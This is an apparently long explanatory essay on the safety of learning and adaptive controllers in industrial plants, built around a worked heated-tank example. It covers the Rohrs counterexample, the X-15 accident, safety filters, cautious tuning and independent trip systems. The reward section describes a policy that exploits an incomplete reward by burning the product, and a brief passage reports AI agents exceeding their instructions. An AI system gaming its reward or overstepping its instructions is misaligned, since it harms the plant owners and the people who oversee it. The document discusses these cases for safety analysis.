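The drift arises because the update rule multiplies the measured output by the tracking error. Both contain the wave, so their product contains sin² 8t, which equals ½ − ½ cos 16t. The cosine averages out over time, but the ½ steadily pushes k_y down from its starting value of −0.65. This would do no harm if the plant consisted only of its main part, because every negative k_y would keep the loop stable. With the fast part included, the equation for the loop gives a stability limit of about −17. Below that value, each correction arrives late enough to reinforce the error.

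A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's amplitude, so halving the amplitude makes the drift take four times as long. Even a constant disturbance eventually caused instability. Rohrs and colleagues found no disturbance frequency at which the algorithms they tested could counter the drift when setpoints were constant. This is worrying for factories, where constant setpoints and a little electrical hum are normal.

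The loop became unstable faster when the setpoint varied at 16.1 radians a second, or about two and a half cycles a second. At that frequency, the plant's delay makes the controller's corrections reinforce errors instead of reducing them. The output and the adjustable numbers both grew until the loop failed. A similar wave at 8 radians a second caused no instability in the simulation. The test signals that engineers add to prevent this failure therefore have to be slow as well as informative, or they can cause it.

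Researchers argued about how much this proved. In an earlier version of the paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that existing adaptive algorithms could not be used with confidence in practice. In the 1985 version, they limited that verdict to the algorithms as published and called for work on how the adaptive systems already in use differed from them. Karl Johan Åström, a leading researcher in adaptive control, described one such difference in a commentary printed with the 1985 version. Several practical systems followed a principle he summed up as "don't fit a model to bad data". They monitored whether their data were informative, and added test signals or stopped adapting when they weren't.

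The slow instability is specific to controllers that keep learning. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) describe it as a new phenomenon that does not occur in feedback loops with fixed parameters. The problem is also not limited to the algorithms of the 1980s. Adaptive iterative learning control improves a repeated task, such as a robot's movement, from one run to the next. Altın and Barton built a version of the counterexample for this method and found the same lack of robustness.

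### The standard repairs and their costs

Engineers have four standard ways to make online learning more robust, and each of them gives up some ability to learn.

| Repair | How it would work in the tank | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | The controller ignores prediction errors below 0.2 °C, so small disturbances can't move its estimates | A heater that has lost 5% of its strength causes an error of only 0.15 °C a minute, and the controller never corrects for it |
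| Projection | The controller may learn only heater strengths between 8 and 12 | If a technician fits a heater with a strength of 14, the estimate stops at 12, and a request for 83 °C produces 84 °C |
| Leakage | Each update also pulls the estimate slightly towards a stored value of 10 | If the true strength is 8, the estimate stays somewhat too high, and it creeps back towards 10 whenever the data are uninformative |
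| Normalisation | The controller divides each update by a measure of signal size, so a large signal can't cause a huge jump in the estimates | It adapts more slowly after a large and genuine change |

These repairs can keep the estimates and the plant's signals within finite bounds, but Tsakalis shows that bursts can still occur inside those bounds. Projection makes the bursts smaller. If the learned heater strength can't fall below 8, the worst pair on the invisible line is (8, 0.04), and the request for 83 °C takes the tank to 83.75 °C instead of 86 °C. A narrow range therefore protects the tank well if the engineer knows in advance where the true value lies.

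Tsakalis proved that dead zones give no useful limit on peak errors if the plant's true values vary over time, however slowly. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues have a stronger result for projection. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, they prove that it is robust to unmodelled dynamics when the plant is linear, does not change over time, and has sensors that can measure all its internal states. Many factory processes would fail the last condition, since a large vessel may have only a few temperature probes.

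Anderson's *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (2005) treats both bursting and the Rohrs counterexample as problems with known explanations and remedies. That seems fair as far as the theory goes, but engineers still have to choose the dead zone, the range and the leak for each plant. A bad choice brings back the original problem or stops the controller from learning anything useful.

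### The X-15 accident

An adaptive controller contributed to a fatal accident long before this theory existed. On 15 November 1967, US Air Force pilot Michael Adams died when the X-15-3, an experimental rocket plane, broke up in flight. Its MH-96 controller adjusted its own gains, which set how strongly the control surfaces responded to an error. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, reports that the controller raised each gain until signs of oscillation appeared, then lowered it.

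The X-15's adaptive control system had a good record, and NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) rates it above fixed gains for flights out of the atmosphere. But large, slow signals could saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation the controller was monitoring. The gain then rose when it should have fallen. On two flights the plane briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

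Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the last flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, arcing in an experiment's motor disturbed the plane's electrical system. Nobody had tested that equipment for flight conditions. The plane drifted off its heading and went into a spin three minutes after the arcing began. It came out of the spin into an upside-down dive, and the MH-96 began to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. Seventeen seconds later the plane started to break up. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the oscillation destroyed it, and that disengaging the adaptive system would probably have prevented this. They also think ground control could have saved the plane by calling off the flight at the first clear signs of trouble.

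Dydek and colleagues simulated a modern adaptive controller on the same aircraft, and it recovered. They assumed that the electrical fault caused a sudden 80% loss of control on one side. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) used reconstructed flight data and found a more complicated combination of electrical, instrument and control failures, from which the simulated controller might not have recovered.

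### Drift after a change of material or equipment

The plant can change even when a model's parameters are frozen. CISA lists this kind of drift among the main risks of AI in operational technology and warns that changes to a production process can make a model less accurate. Its guidance gives no figures for how often this happens or how large the errors become.

Drift can go unnoticed for the same reason that steady data are uninformative. Suppose the tank's model learned from a liquid that needs twice as much heat for each degree, so that its values of 5 and 0.025 were correct. The factory then switches to the ordinary liquid, whose correct values are 10 and 0.05. The tank still needs a power of 0.3 to stay at 80 °C, so the operator's screen looks the same. But when a recipe calls for 83 °C, the tank reaches 86 °C. A larger increase could take the tank past its operating limit.

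An engineer could find this problem by comparing the model's prediction with the actual temperature after each change of setpoint, although a faulty probe can produce a similar mismatch. Checking the average temperature would not reveal the problem.

An online learner would correct itself after the first bad step, but it can't prevent that step. Tsakalis describes the general case, in which the plant's true values can change while the data are uninformative without affecting the error the algorithm learns from. The resulting mistake appears when conditions change. A plant that makes one product for months and then switches is therefore difficult even for a controller that never stops learning.

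The controller at Yokkaichi, which has kept working through large swings in the weather, is the best evidence that a learned controller can cope with change. But engineers can foresee weather and include it in a simulator, while they may not foresee a new supplier's raw material or a repair that alters a pipe. Failures from such changes are easy to demonstrate with an equation, but companies have little reason to publish their own failures.

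### Rewards that leave something out

A controller trained by reinforcement learning can have an accurate model of the plant and still do the wrong thing, because its reward leaves out something important to the factory. The tank's reward counted distance from the setpoint, electricity use and violations of the operating limit. Suppose the liquid burns onto the heater above half power. Full power warms the tank from 20 to 80 °C in seven minutes, while half power takes eighteen. Full power therefore earns a much higher reward, because every minute far from the setpoint lowers the score, and more training would only make the policy burn the product more consistently.

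Torraca Neto and colleagues measured a milder version of this fault in a 2026 gas-platform simulation. It arose because the reward penalised overheating too weakly. The learned policy would have looked successful to anyone who checked only the tracking error. The simulation is good evidence that the fault can arise in realistic training, but it provides little evidence of how often the fault occurs in factories.

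A reward can also measure a proxy for the intended result. The MH-96 was not a reinforcement learner, but it had this problem. It adjusted its gain according to oscillation in one frequency band, and it could not distinguish a masked signal in that band from a stable aircraft. A factory controller scored on a single temperature probe has a similar weakness, because it can score well in a badly mixed tank where the liquid is too hot everywhere except near the probe.

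General-purpose agents can also do things that nobody intended. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each described agents, none of them factory systems, that had exceeded their instructions. Anthropic described its cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, and ABC News reported OpenAI's.

### Data that the controller's own actions produced

Most factory records come from plants that a controller was already running. The recorded temperatures therefore reflect that controller's actions as well as the plant's own behavior, and software that learns from them can confuse the two.

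When a disturbance moves the tank away from 80 °C under its ordinary feedback rule, u = 0.3 + 0.05(80 − T), 55% of the error disappears each minute. If the learner also has to estimate the temperature of the surroundings, it can fit these records perfectly with either the true equation or a model in which the heater has no effect, the surroundings are at 80 °C, and the difference between the tank's temperature and theirs shrinks by 55% each minute. At 76 °C, for example, both predict 78.2 °C a minute later.

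A controller that used the second model would switch the heater off to save electricity, because the model predicts that the tank stays at 80 °C without heating. The real tank would cool by 3 °C in the first minute. More records made under the same rule could not have exposed the error, because the heater power never varied independently of the temperature.

A model that engineers or software identify from a plant's behaviour is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so a new controller designed from that model may make the plant unstable. Anderson's 2005 paper lists this among the classic failures of adaptive control. The danger is greatest when the new controller differs a lot from the old one, and a large difference is often the reason for installing it.

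Repeated retraining can make this worse, because a controller that works well records little data about emergencies. If it keeps the tank between 79 and 81 °C, its next training set will contain almost nothing about 88 °C. Yokogawa's clean-room project avoided some of this problem because its software could experiment on the real equipment, but there are fewer chances to do that safely in a chemical plant. The confusion of controller and plant follows from the equations, but its effect on working factories remains largely unmeasured.

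### Several learners on one plant

Two learning controllers that each work well alone can perform badly together. Suppose the tank has two heaters, each with a strength of 10 and its own controller. Each controller normally runs at a power of 0.15 and adds 0.095 for every degree below 80 °C. If only one controller made corrections, a tank at 79 °C would return to 80 °C in one minute. With both making corrections, the temperature goes to 80.95 °C, then 79.10 °C, then 80.86 °C, and the swings take about fourteen minutes to shrink by half.

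If the controllers learn online, each one attributes the whole correction to its own heater and estimates a strength of 20. Both then halve their response, and the swings stop. This works only while nothing changes. When one controller goes offline for maintenance, the other reacts too weakly until it learns that its heater's strength is 10. When the first returns, the two overshoot again. Each controller's estimate depends on what the other is doing, so testing either one alone would not show how they behave together.

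On the X-15, two adaptive loops competed for the same equipment because the pitch and roll controls used the same tail surfaces. NASA reports that the pilot lost control of roll when pitch commands used up the available movement, and that this also happened after the spin on the last flight.

There is less evidence about how learning controllers affect one another in factories than in aviation. Several learned controllers work together at the Fadhili gas plant, but the published results don't establish whether they disturb one another. Kovalenko and colleagues warn that the local decisions of separate agents are often hard to check against the goals of the whole factory. They propose a central controller that sets the bounds within which each agent may adapt. That could stop two learning controllers from driving the tank to dangerous temperatures, but they could still counteract each other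 within the bounds. Engineers would therefore still need to test them together and repeat the test whenever one changes.

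## Limits on what the controller may do

Engineers can restrict what a learning controller does to the plant by placing a check between its software and equipment such as a heater or valve. The check changes or blocks dangerous commands. The simplest check is an upper limit on heater power. The most elaborate ones let a command through only after computing how the plant could be returned to a safe state afterward.

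*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) distinguishes hard safety, where the process stays within its limits at every step, from statistical safety, where it does so on average. A tank that alternates between 60 and 100 °C can have an average temperature below its operating limit of 90 °C, yet it repeatedly exceeds that limit and gets hot enough to cause harm. According to the survey, process plants typically need hard safety both during training and in service. Standard methods for constrained reinforcement learning mostly offer statistical safety, and only after training.

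### Fixed bounds and rate limits

A fixed bound caps the requested command at a value an engineer chose in advance. If the tank's heater power can't exceed 0.35, the tank can't settle above 20 + 200 × 0.35 = 90 °C, whatever the learned software requests. The bound works even if the temperature probe is broken, because it doesn't use the probe.

Limiting power to 0.35 slows the plant. Warming the tank from 20 to 80 °C takes 38 minutes at that power, compared with seven at full power. The choice of 0.35 also depends on conditions that can change. If the room warms from 20 to 30 °C, the tank can settle at 100 °C under the same limit.

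A rate limit restricts how fast a command may change. Suppose the power may change by at most 0.05 a minute, and a faulty policy commands full power when the tank is at 80 °C. The tank then crosses 90 °C in the seventh minute instead of the second, which gives an operator time to react. But the limit only delays the overheating, and it can hinder recovery. If the policy starts to reduce the power at 89.7 °C, it can do so by only 0.05 a minute, and the tank still climbs to 94.2 °C. Engineers can avoid this slow recovery by limiting only increases in power.

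The fixed rules around the two valves at Yokkaichi belong to this simple family, as does the method in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025). Many chemical plants follow a recipe, a fixed series of steps carried out by simple controllers, and this method lets the software choose only the numbers in it. A recipe for the tank might be "heat at power p up to temperature S, then hold 80 °C with strength k", where the learner chooses p, S and k. Brandner and Lucia report that this needs far less data than ordinary reinforcement learning and handles constraints better, and an engineer can read the result. But the recipe's form doesn't guarantee safety if the learner can set S to 95 °C, so the numbers need bounds too.

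### Control barrier functions

A bound of 0.35 is needlessly strict while the tank is cold. A control barrier function lets the permitted power depend on the temperature. For the tank, a suitable function is h(T) = 90 − T, the gap to the operating limit, which is positive as long as the tank is below 90 °C. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the rule for a system that acts in steps:

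h(T_next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(T), where 0 < γ ≤ 1.

With γ = 0.2, the temperature may close at most 20% of the gap each minute. At 85 °C the gap is 5 degrees, so the tank may warm by 1 degree. It loses 3.25 degrees a minute to the room, so the heater may add 4.25, which means u can be at most 0.425. The safety filter therefore cuts a request for 0.8 from the learning controller to 0.425 and passes a request for 0.3 unchanged. At any temperature, the filter applies the smaller of the requested power and 1.7 − 0.015T.

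Under this rule, a tank that starts below 90 °C never reaches that temperature, because it keeps at least 80% of its remaining gap every minute. For this to hold, the controller must have at least one command that satisfies the rule in every safe state. The tank meets this condition because it always cools when the heater is off. A reactor with a heat-producing reaction might not, because the reaction can release heat faster than the cooling system removes it.

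γ sets how cautious the filter is. At 85 °C, the filter blocked a power of 0.8, although this would have taken the tank only to 89.75 °C, which is within the 90 °C limit. With γ = 1, it would have allowed any power up to 0.825. The lower γ slows the approach to the limit and leaves some room for error.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem from the 1940s. They also prove that if noise or a modelling error pushes the system out of the safe region, commands that obey the rule bring it back. For example, if the tank is at 92 °C, its rule requires a temperature of 91.6 °C or less a minute later.

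Two practical problems arise on faster machines. When there are many commands to adjust at once, the filter usually has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) note in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* that standard solvers are hard to use at very high frequencies, so they derive a direct formula, like the one for the tank. A fast process can also cross its limit and return between two checks. *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) handles this with a margin that covers the most the system could change before the next check.

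### Predictive safety filters

Some commands cause harm only after a delay. Suppose the tank's heater has a thick casing, so that each command heats the liquid one minute late. The tank is at 85 °C, the last command was 0.3, and the learning controller now requests full power. The last command has already determined that the next temperature will be 84.75 °C, so a filter that checks only the next minute allows the request. A minute later the tank reaches 91.5 °C, and no command sent after the full-power one can prevent it.

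*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) proposes a filter that plans several steps ahead. The filter needs the current state, the requested command, a model of the plant and a set of states in which a known controller can keep the plant safe. At every step, it looks for a plan that starts as close as possible to the requested command, respects all limits on the way and ends in the known safe set. It then applies the first command of that plan. If it finds no such plan, it continues with the last one it found, and the known controller takes over when that plan runs out.

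For the tank with the slow heater, the escape route is to switch the heater off. The filter reduces the requested power from 1 to 0.848 because, if the heater runs at 0.848 for a minute and is then switched off, the tank peaks just under 90 °C and then cools.

Predictions become less reliable further ahead, so the filter leaves a larger margin from the limits in the later steps of a plan. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's example, this margin takes up about 38% of the allowed range by the end of a 20-step plan. They prove that the plant stays within its limits at all times with a probability the engineer chooses. They assume that the model's error stays below a known bound, that feedback can correct small deviations from the plan, that the final set is safe, and that a valid plan exists at the start.

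The filter was tested on learning software that had to swing a simulated pendulum upright, to 180 degrees, without passing 185. The software succeeded after eight attempts, about 30 seconds of simulated time, and broke no limits. It did break them when run without the filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

The filter's weak point is its assumptions. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even minor deviations from the model can make the original filter fail and put the plant at risk. They add a second calculation that always has a solution and steers the plant back to states where the filter works. They demonstrate this method only on numerical examples.

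### Switching to a fallback controller

The computer scientist Lui Sha developed the Simplex architecture, in which a complicated controller runs the plant while a simple, well-tested fallback controller stands by. A monitor switches to the fallback before the plant leaves the region from which the fallback can recover. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the fallback, however complicated the main controller is.

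The hard part is deciding when to switch to the fallback. Suppose the tank's fallback takes one minute to take effect, and the heater may run at full power during that minute, raising the temperature from T to 0.95T + 11. To stay below the trip limit of 95 °C, the switch must happen by about 88.4 °C. To stay below the operating limit of 90 °C, it must happen by about 83.1 °C.

These figures assume that the monitor checks the tank's temperature continuously. If it checks once a minute, it could find the tank at 88.3 °C and do nothing, find it at 94.9 °C a minute later, and bring in the fallback only when the tank is at 101 °C. A monitor this slow would have to switch to the fallback at 81.5 °C. Ordinary fluctuations around the setpoint could then trigger the monitor repeatedly, and operators would be tempted to disable it.

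Engineers can combine switching with a filter. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a robot's filter makes a fixed number of attempts to find a safe action close to the requested one, and switches to a fallback policy if it finds none. Both the fallback policy and the test for safe actions are learned, so this design loses the main advantage of Sha's, in which the part everyone relies on is simple enough to verify.

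### Cautious exploration

All these limits restrict commands during operation. Tuning a controller on a real machine poses a different problem, because the tuning software must try settings that may be unsafe.

SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, starts with settings that engineers already know to be safe. It uses a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to estimate the result of each untried setting and the uncertainty of that estimate. It tries only settings whose estimated results are safe even at the pessimistic end of the uncertainty range. Each trial reduces the uncertainty about similar settings, so the set of settings it can try may grow.

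A simplified version adjusts the tank's control strength, k, which starts at 0.05. A correction may overshoot the setpoint by at most half (0.5) of the error it corrects. The engineer knows that the overshoot grows by at most 0.1 for every 0.01 added to k, and that measurements of it are off by at most 0.1. The software measures no overshoot at 0.05, so it may try values up to 0.09. It measures none at 0.09 either, so it may go up to 0.13, where it measures an overshoot of 0.35. It may then go only to 0.135. The true boundary is at 0.145, so the software never crosses it, and the best value, 0.095, is within the range it may try.

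The method's safety depends on the engineer's assumption about how quickly things can get worse. If the engineer had wrongly assumed a growth of only 0.02 per step of 0.01, the first trial could have been k = 0.25, which makes the temperature swings grow.

SafeOpt itself relies on an assumption that is much harder to check. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, identify two problems. Programmers usually replace the proven uncertainty bounds with a rule of thumb, such as two standard deviations, which voids the theoretical guarantee. The proven bounds also require a limit on the complexity of the unknown function (its norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space), and engineers currently have no reliable way to derive this limit from what they know about a machine. Both problems led to safety violations in numerical experiments.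 Fiedler and colleagues therefore propose LoSBO, which relies on a maximum slope and a maximum measurement error, as in the tank example.

Practitioners have been less strict. *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (König, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) says that three standard deviations are enough in practice. The paper reports tuning a simulated rotary drive with GoOSE, a relative of SafeOpt that explores new settings only when they look useful. GoOSE broke no limits, while a standard method that may try unsafe settings broke them five times. However, GoOSE needed about twice as many trials to reach the same result.

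In *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization*, Khosravi, König and colleagues (2020) compared SafeOpt with the standard method on a simulated grinding machine. SafeOpt broke the limit a median of five times, compared with once for the standard method, because it is designed to explore close to the boundary. With more cautious assumptions, the median fell to zero, but the tuning took longer to converge. An algorithm designed for safety can therefore be more dangerous than a standard one if its statistical model understates uncertainty.

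### Correcting a policy trained on old records

Chemical companies have plenty of plant records but few chances to experiment. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on the records alone. This avoids risky trials but leaves the policy unreliable in situations the records rarely contain. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to correct such a policy while it runs.

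The correction uses a second learned model, which predicts how far the process will be from its setpoints after an action. The model's structure makes this predicted distance a convex function of the action, with a single minimum. At each step, the software moves the policy's proposed action some way toward that minimum. For example, when the tank is at 76 °C, the minimum is at a power of 0.68. If the policy proposes 0.9, one correction might reduce the power to about 0.8.

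Durkin and colleagues simulated a one-cubic-metre reactor in which a polymer forms and releases heat. The reactor operates at around 350 K (77 °C), and above roughly 365 K the reaction can run away. The training records came from 100 runs of randomly tuned conventional controllers on each of three tasks. Durkin and colleagues corrected two kinds of policy. Behaviour cloning imitates the recorded actions, while implicit Q-learning also estimates which of them led to good results. In the table, the worst conventional run scores 0 and the best scores 100.

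| Policy | Start-up | Change to a lower polymer concentration | Change to a higher polymer concentration | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 | 39.5 |
| Behaviour cloning, corrected | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 | 71.3 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 92.0 |
| Implicit Q-learning, corrected | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 | 92.3 |

The correction greatly improved the weak policy and barely changed the strong policy's mean score. During start-up, it lowered the strong policy's mean from 98.6 to 96.7 but raised its worst score from 72.7 to 81.1, a trade-off a plant manager might well accept.

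Choosing a model by its predictive accuracy can lead to worse corrections. In one case, an ordinary neural network predicted the cost far better than the convex one, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.73, but corrections based on it worked less well. The two models often disagreed about whether the coolant should become warmer or colder.

Despite the paper's title, this method offers no hard guarantee. It steers the process towards its setpoints but has no constraint that prevents the temperature from reaching 365 K. The experiment also ran the policies in the same simulator that had produced their training records, so it did not test them on a plant that had changed since those records were made.

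### When the probe is wrong

Filters based on measurements fail if the measurements are wrong. Suppose the tank's probe reads 8 °C too low and the learning controller keeps requesting full heat. The barrier filter calculates correctly, but it uses the displayed temperature. The display settles at 88 °C, below the limit, while the tank's actual temperature settles at 96 °C.

When the display reads 88 °C, the displayed temperature is 2 degrees below the limit, and the filter permits a rise of 0.4 degrees. It calculates that the tank will lose 3.4 degrees to the room, so it allows the heater to add 3.8. The tank is actually at 96 °C and loses 3.8 degrees, so its temperature stays constant and the display never shows the permitted rise. Self-diagnosis could use this mismatch as a clue, but the filter itself does not use it.

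If the tank's true temperature starts at 80 °C, it passes 90 °C in the fifth minute and 95 °C in the thirteenth. At 95 °C, the independent safety system, which has its own sensor, should shut the tank down. The switch to the fallback controller would not trigger, because it requires a displayed temperature of 88.4 °C and the filter holds the display at 88 °C.

A wrong model can do the same damage even when the probe is perfect. If a technician fits a heater with a strength of 14 but the filter still assumes 10, the tank settles at 95.4 °C. In both cases the proof behind the filter remains valid, but only for a tank with the probe and heater it assumes. *Safety Critical Model Predictive Control Using Discrete-Time Control Density Functions* (2025) openly states its assumption that the full state is measured at every step.

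The table compares the limits on the same tank. The middle column assumes an accurate probe, and the last column assumes the faulty one and no independent safety system.

| Limit | Time to warm from 20 to 80 °C | Highest true temperature if the probe reads 8 °C low and the learner requests full heat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 minutes | Rises towards 220 °C |
| Power of at most 0.35 | 38 minutes | 90 °C |
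| Barrier filter with γ = 0.2 | 10 minutes | 96 °C |
| Switch to fallback at 88.4 °C | 7 minutes | About 103 °C |

Only the crudest limit still works when the probe is wrong in this way. Engineers could make the barrier filter equally safe against this fault by setting its limit to 84 °C instead of 90 °C. However, the filter would then interfere much more when the tank is close to its setpoint, and the engineers would have to know in advance that the probe will never be wrong by more than 8 degrees.

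### Limits that clash or add up

Limits that are safe individually can be unsafe together. If the tank has two heaters, each limited to a power of 0.35, either heater alone can bring the tank to 90 °C at most, but both together can bring it to 160 °C. The engineer also needs to limit their total power.

Safe limits are easy to identify for two heaters but much harder for a reactor. Durkin and colleagues kept the feed of initiator (the chemical that starts the reaction) and the coolant temperature within realistic ranges, but aggressive control inside those ranges could still make the reaction run away. The exact danger point depends on how much initiator is already in the reactor, so a safe limit on the coolant temperature would have to change with that amount, which the controller has no sensor to measure.

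Limits can also contradict each other. Suppose the tank has the barrier filter and the rate limit of 0.05 a minute in either direction, and warms up from cold at full power. When it reaches 56.8 °C, the filter caps the power at 0.85. The previous power was 0.97, so the rate limit allows nothing below 0.92. No power satisfies both limits, so the engineer must decide beforehand which one takes priority.

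### The cost in performance

Most of the performance loss from a filter comes from blocking commands that would have done no harm. At 76 °C, the barrier filter cuts the reinforcement learner's power command from 0.68 to 0.56, although the higher power posed no immediate danger, and the tank reaches 78.8 °C instead of 80 °C.

The learner can adapt to the filter if it trains with the filter in place. *FAITH* (2026) removed the filter's effect from training and found that the policy performed its task less well, because it had not adapted to the filter. Safety also fell slightly. *Turning Safety into Competence* reports that policies trained with a filter learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides, and it describes using the same filter in training and in service as critical. An engineer who later changes γ or replaces the filter therefore also changes the learned controller's environment,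 and should test the two together again.

### Experiments on real machines

Hardware tests of these methods have mostly used vehicles and precision machinery. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a driver tried to race a real vehicle around an oval track while a learned filter corrected the commands. The filter changed the driver's steering by up to 0.6 radians (34 degrees), slowed the vehicle ahead of a turn, and kept it on the track when the driver misjudged a bend. Each calculation took about 3 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a process as slow as the tank.

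*A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) applies a predictive safety filter to a learned policy on a real loader under construction-site conditions. A conservative margin covers errors in the filter's prediction model. According to the paper, filters that correct only the next command can be short-sighted, overcautious or prone to oscillation.

Cautious tuning has the longest record on factory equipment. After their disappointing simulations, Khosravi and colleagues used the standard method with extra precautions on the real grinding machine instead of SafeOpt. Fixed limits in the drive restricted travel to 137 mm and speed to 315 mm a second. The software first raised the strength of each control loop until vibration crossed a threshold, then kept the loop at or below 75% of the strength reached. After 46 experiments, the machine performed more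 than 20% better than with its original settings, and its initial overshoot had halved.

The procedure measured each loop's limit separately and ignored how the loops affect each other, which is the same problem as with the two heaters. The 25% margin may cover that interaction, but the experiment doesn't show that it does. The method also finds the unsafe range by briefly entering it, which is acceptable for a vibrating grinding axis but would be reckless in a reactor where the reaction could run away.

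In *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023) ran SafeOpt on a physical industrial positioning stage. Their improved version reduced the average position error by 56% compared with the manufacturer's automatic tuner, but took 37 minutes instead of two. It used the three-standard-deviation rule of thumb, and the comparison covers precision and running time, so it gives little evidence of how well the safety guarantee holds in practice.

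In *Adaptive Bayesian Optimization for High-Precision Motion Systems* (2024), König, Krishnadas and colleagues went on to tune a similar stage during operation while its load and step size changed. If a change leaves the software with no setting it classifies as safe, it returns to settings that engineers supplied at the start. Those settings must be safe under every load the machine will carry.

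The evidence for chemical processes is thinner. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its filter on four connected tanks, but they are simulated, as is Durkin and colleagues' reactor. A positioning stage repeats the same movement every second or so and can stop at once. A hot reactor can't stop at once, so success on a positioning stage is weak evidence that a method will work on a reactor.

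### The argument from equal limits

Some vendors argue that an AI needs no limits beyond those a factory already places on its operators. Control systems prevent operators from entering dangerous settings, so these vendors say an AI that works within the same limits should pose no more risk than an operator. Andrew Waycott, president of the industrial software company TwinThread, made this case to IIoT World at the 2026 Hannover Messe trade fair. He asked why a model can't make a change "if an operator can make that change and you trust it." He said that customers had run the company's software for five years without anyone adjusting the setpoints.

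The argument is correct for limits that keep the plant safe under every possible series of commands. The tank's power bound of 0.35 works equally well whether a person, an AI or a random number generator sets the power. But many operator limits are looser, because the engineers who set them relied on the operator's judgement. For example, an operator might be allowed a power of 0.5 to speed up a warm-up. Five minutes at that power takes the tank from 80 °C to just below 90 °C, and a sensible operator then turns it down. Software that misreads the situation could leave the power at 0.5, and the tank would heat up towards 120 °C.

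How often the controller makes changes matters too. In the IIoT World account, an operator makes a change about once an hour and waits for the result, while the AI adjusts the process continuously. Suppose the tank's feedback rule has a strength of k = 0.14. A single setpoint change from 80 to 80.6 °C moves the temperature by about 0.6 degrees, but if software alternates the setpoint between 79.4 and 80.6 °C every minute, the temperature swings between 78.5 and 81.5 °C. All of these setpoints are within any reasonable limit, and an operator who makes hourly changes would never discover the effect.

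Frequent adjustment lets software correct a mistake within a minute instead of an hour, but only if it can detect the mistake. If a probe is faulty, the software may repeat the mistake every minute.

Operators at different plants tend to make different mistakes. TwinThread, by contrast, promotes spreading an improvement found on one production line to all similar lines. A bad adjustment could spread the same way, and it would fall within each plant's limits as an ordinary, permitted change.

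Waycott's five years of operation are some evidence, but the interview gives no figures for incidents, near misses or manual interventions, and it concerns quality optimisation at the company's own customers. A factory can test the argument for its own equipment by simulating what happens if the software issues the worst permitted commands, in the worst order, as fast as it can. If the simulated equipment stays within safe limits, the operator's limits are good enough for the AI.

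## The independent safety system and the human operator

The barrier filter and the fallback switch read the same probe as the learning controller, so a single fault in that probe can make all three fail. Factories therefore keep two defences outside the controller: the independent safety system and an operator who can notice trouble and take over.

### A separate sensor, logic and valve

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines a safety function as one that puts or keeps equipment in a safe state when a specific hazardous event threatens. For the tank, the event is overheating and the safe state is having the heater's power off.

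The tank's safety system has three parts. A second temperature probe measures the liquid, a small logic unit compares the reading with 95 °C, and a heavy switch called a contactor cuts the heater's power supply. If steam heated the tank, a shut-off valve would replace the contactor.

Each part of the safety system guards against a different fault, and sharing that part with the controller removes the protection. If the trip and the controller share a probe that reads too low, neither responds to overheating. If one computer runs both the control program and the trip, it can freeze with the heater on and the trip disabled. If both use the same contactor, a trip command can't turn the heater off once the contacts have welded shut.

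The trip also has to act in time. The process safety time runs from the start of an upset to the unsafe state. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) divides it into the time before the trip and the time left for the safety system to respond. With the heater stuck at full power from 80 °C, the tank reaches the trip limit of 95 °C after about 2.2 minutes and 100 °C just after three, which leaves about 47 seconds. That is plenty for a contactor, which opens in a fraction of a second. But if the heater had a thick casing and kept heating the liquid at full strength for another minute after the power went off, the tank would reach 101 °C even though the trip worked perfectly. Engineers would have to lower the trip limit to about 93 °C, which would leave the controller a narrower temperature range to work in.

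### Layers of protection

Process engineers think of such defences as layers, each meant to stop an accident if the earlier ones fail. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, ranks the options. ISO/IEC put inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last.

An inherently safe tank would have a heater too weak to overheat it. A heater that adds at most 3.5 degrees a minute warms the tank as slowly as the present heater does when limited to a power of 0.35, but no software, learned or otherwise, can remove the weaker heater's limit. A factory that wants a faster warm-up has to buy the stronger heater and rely on protective devices.

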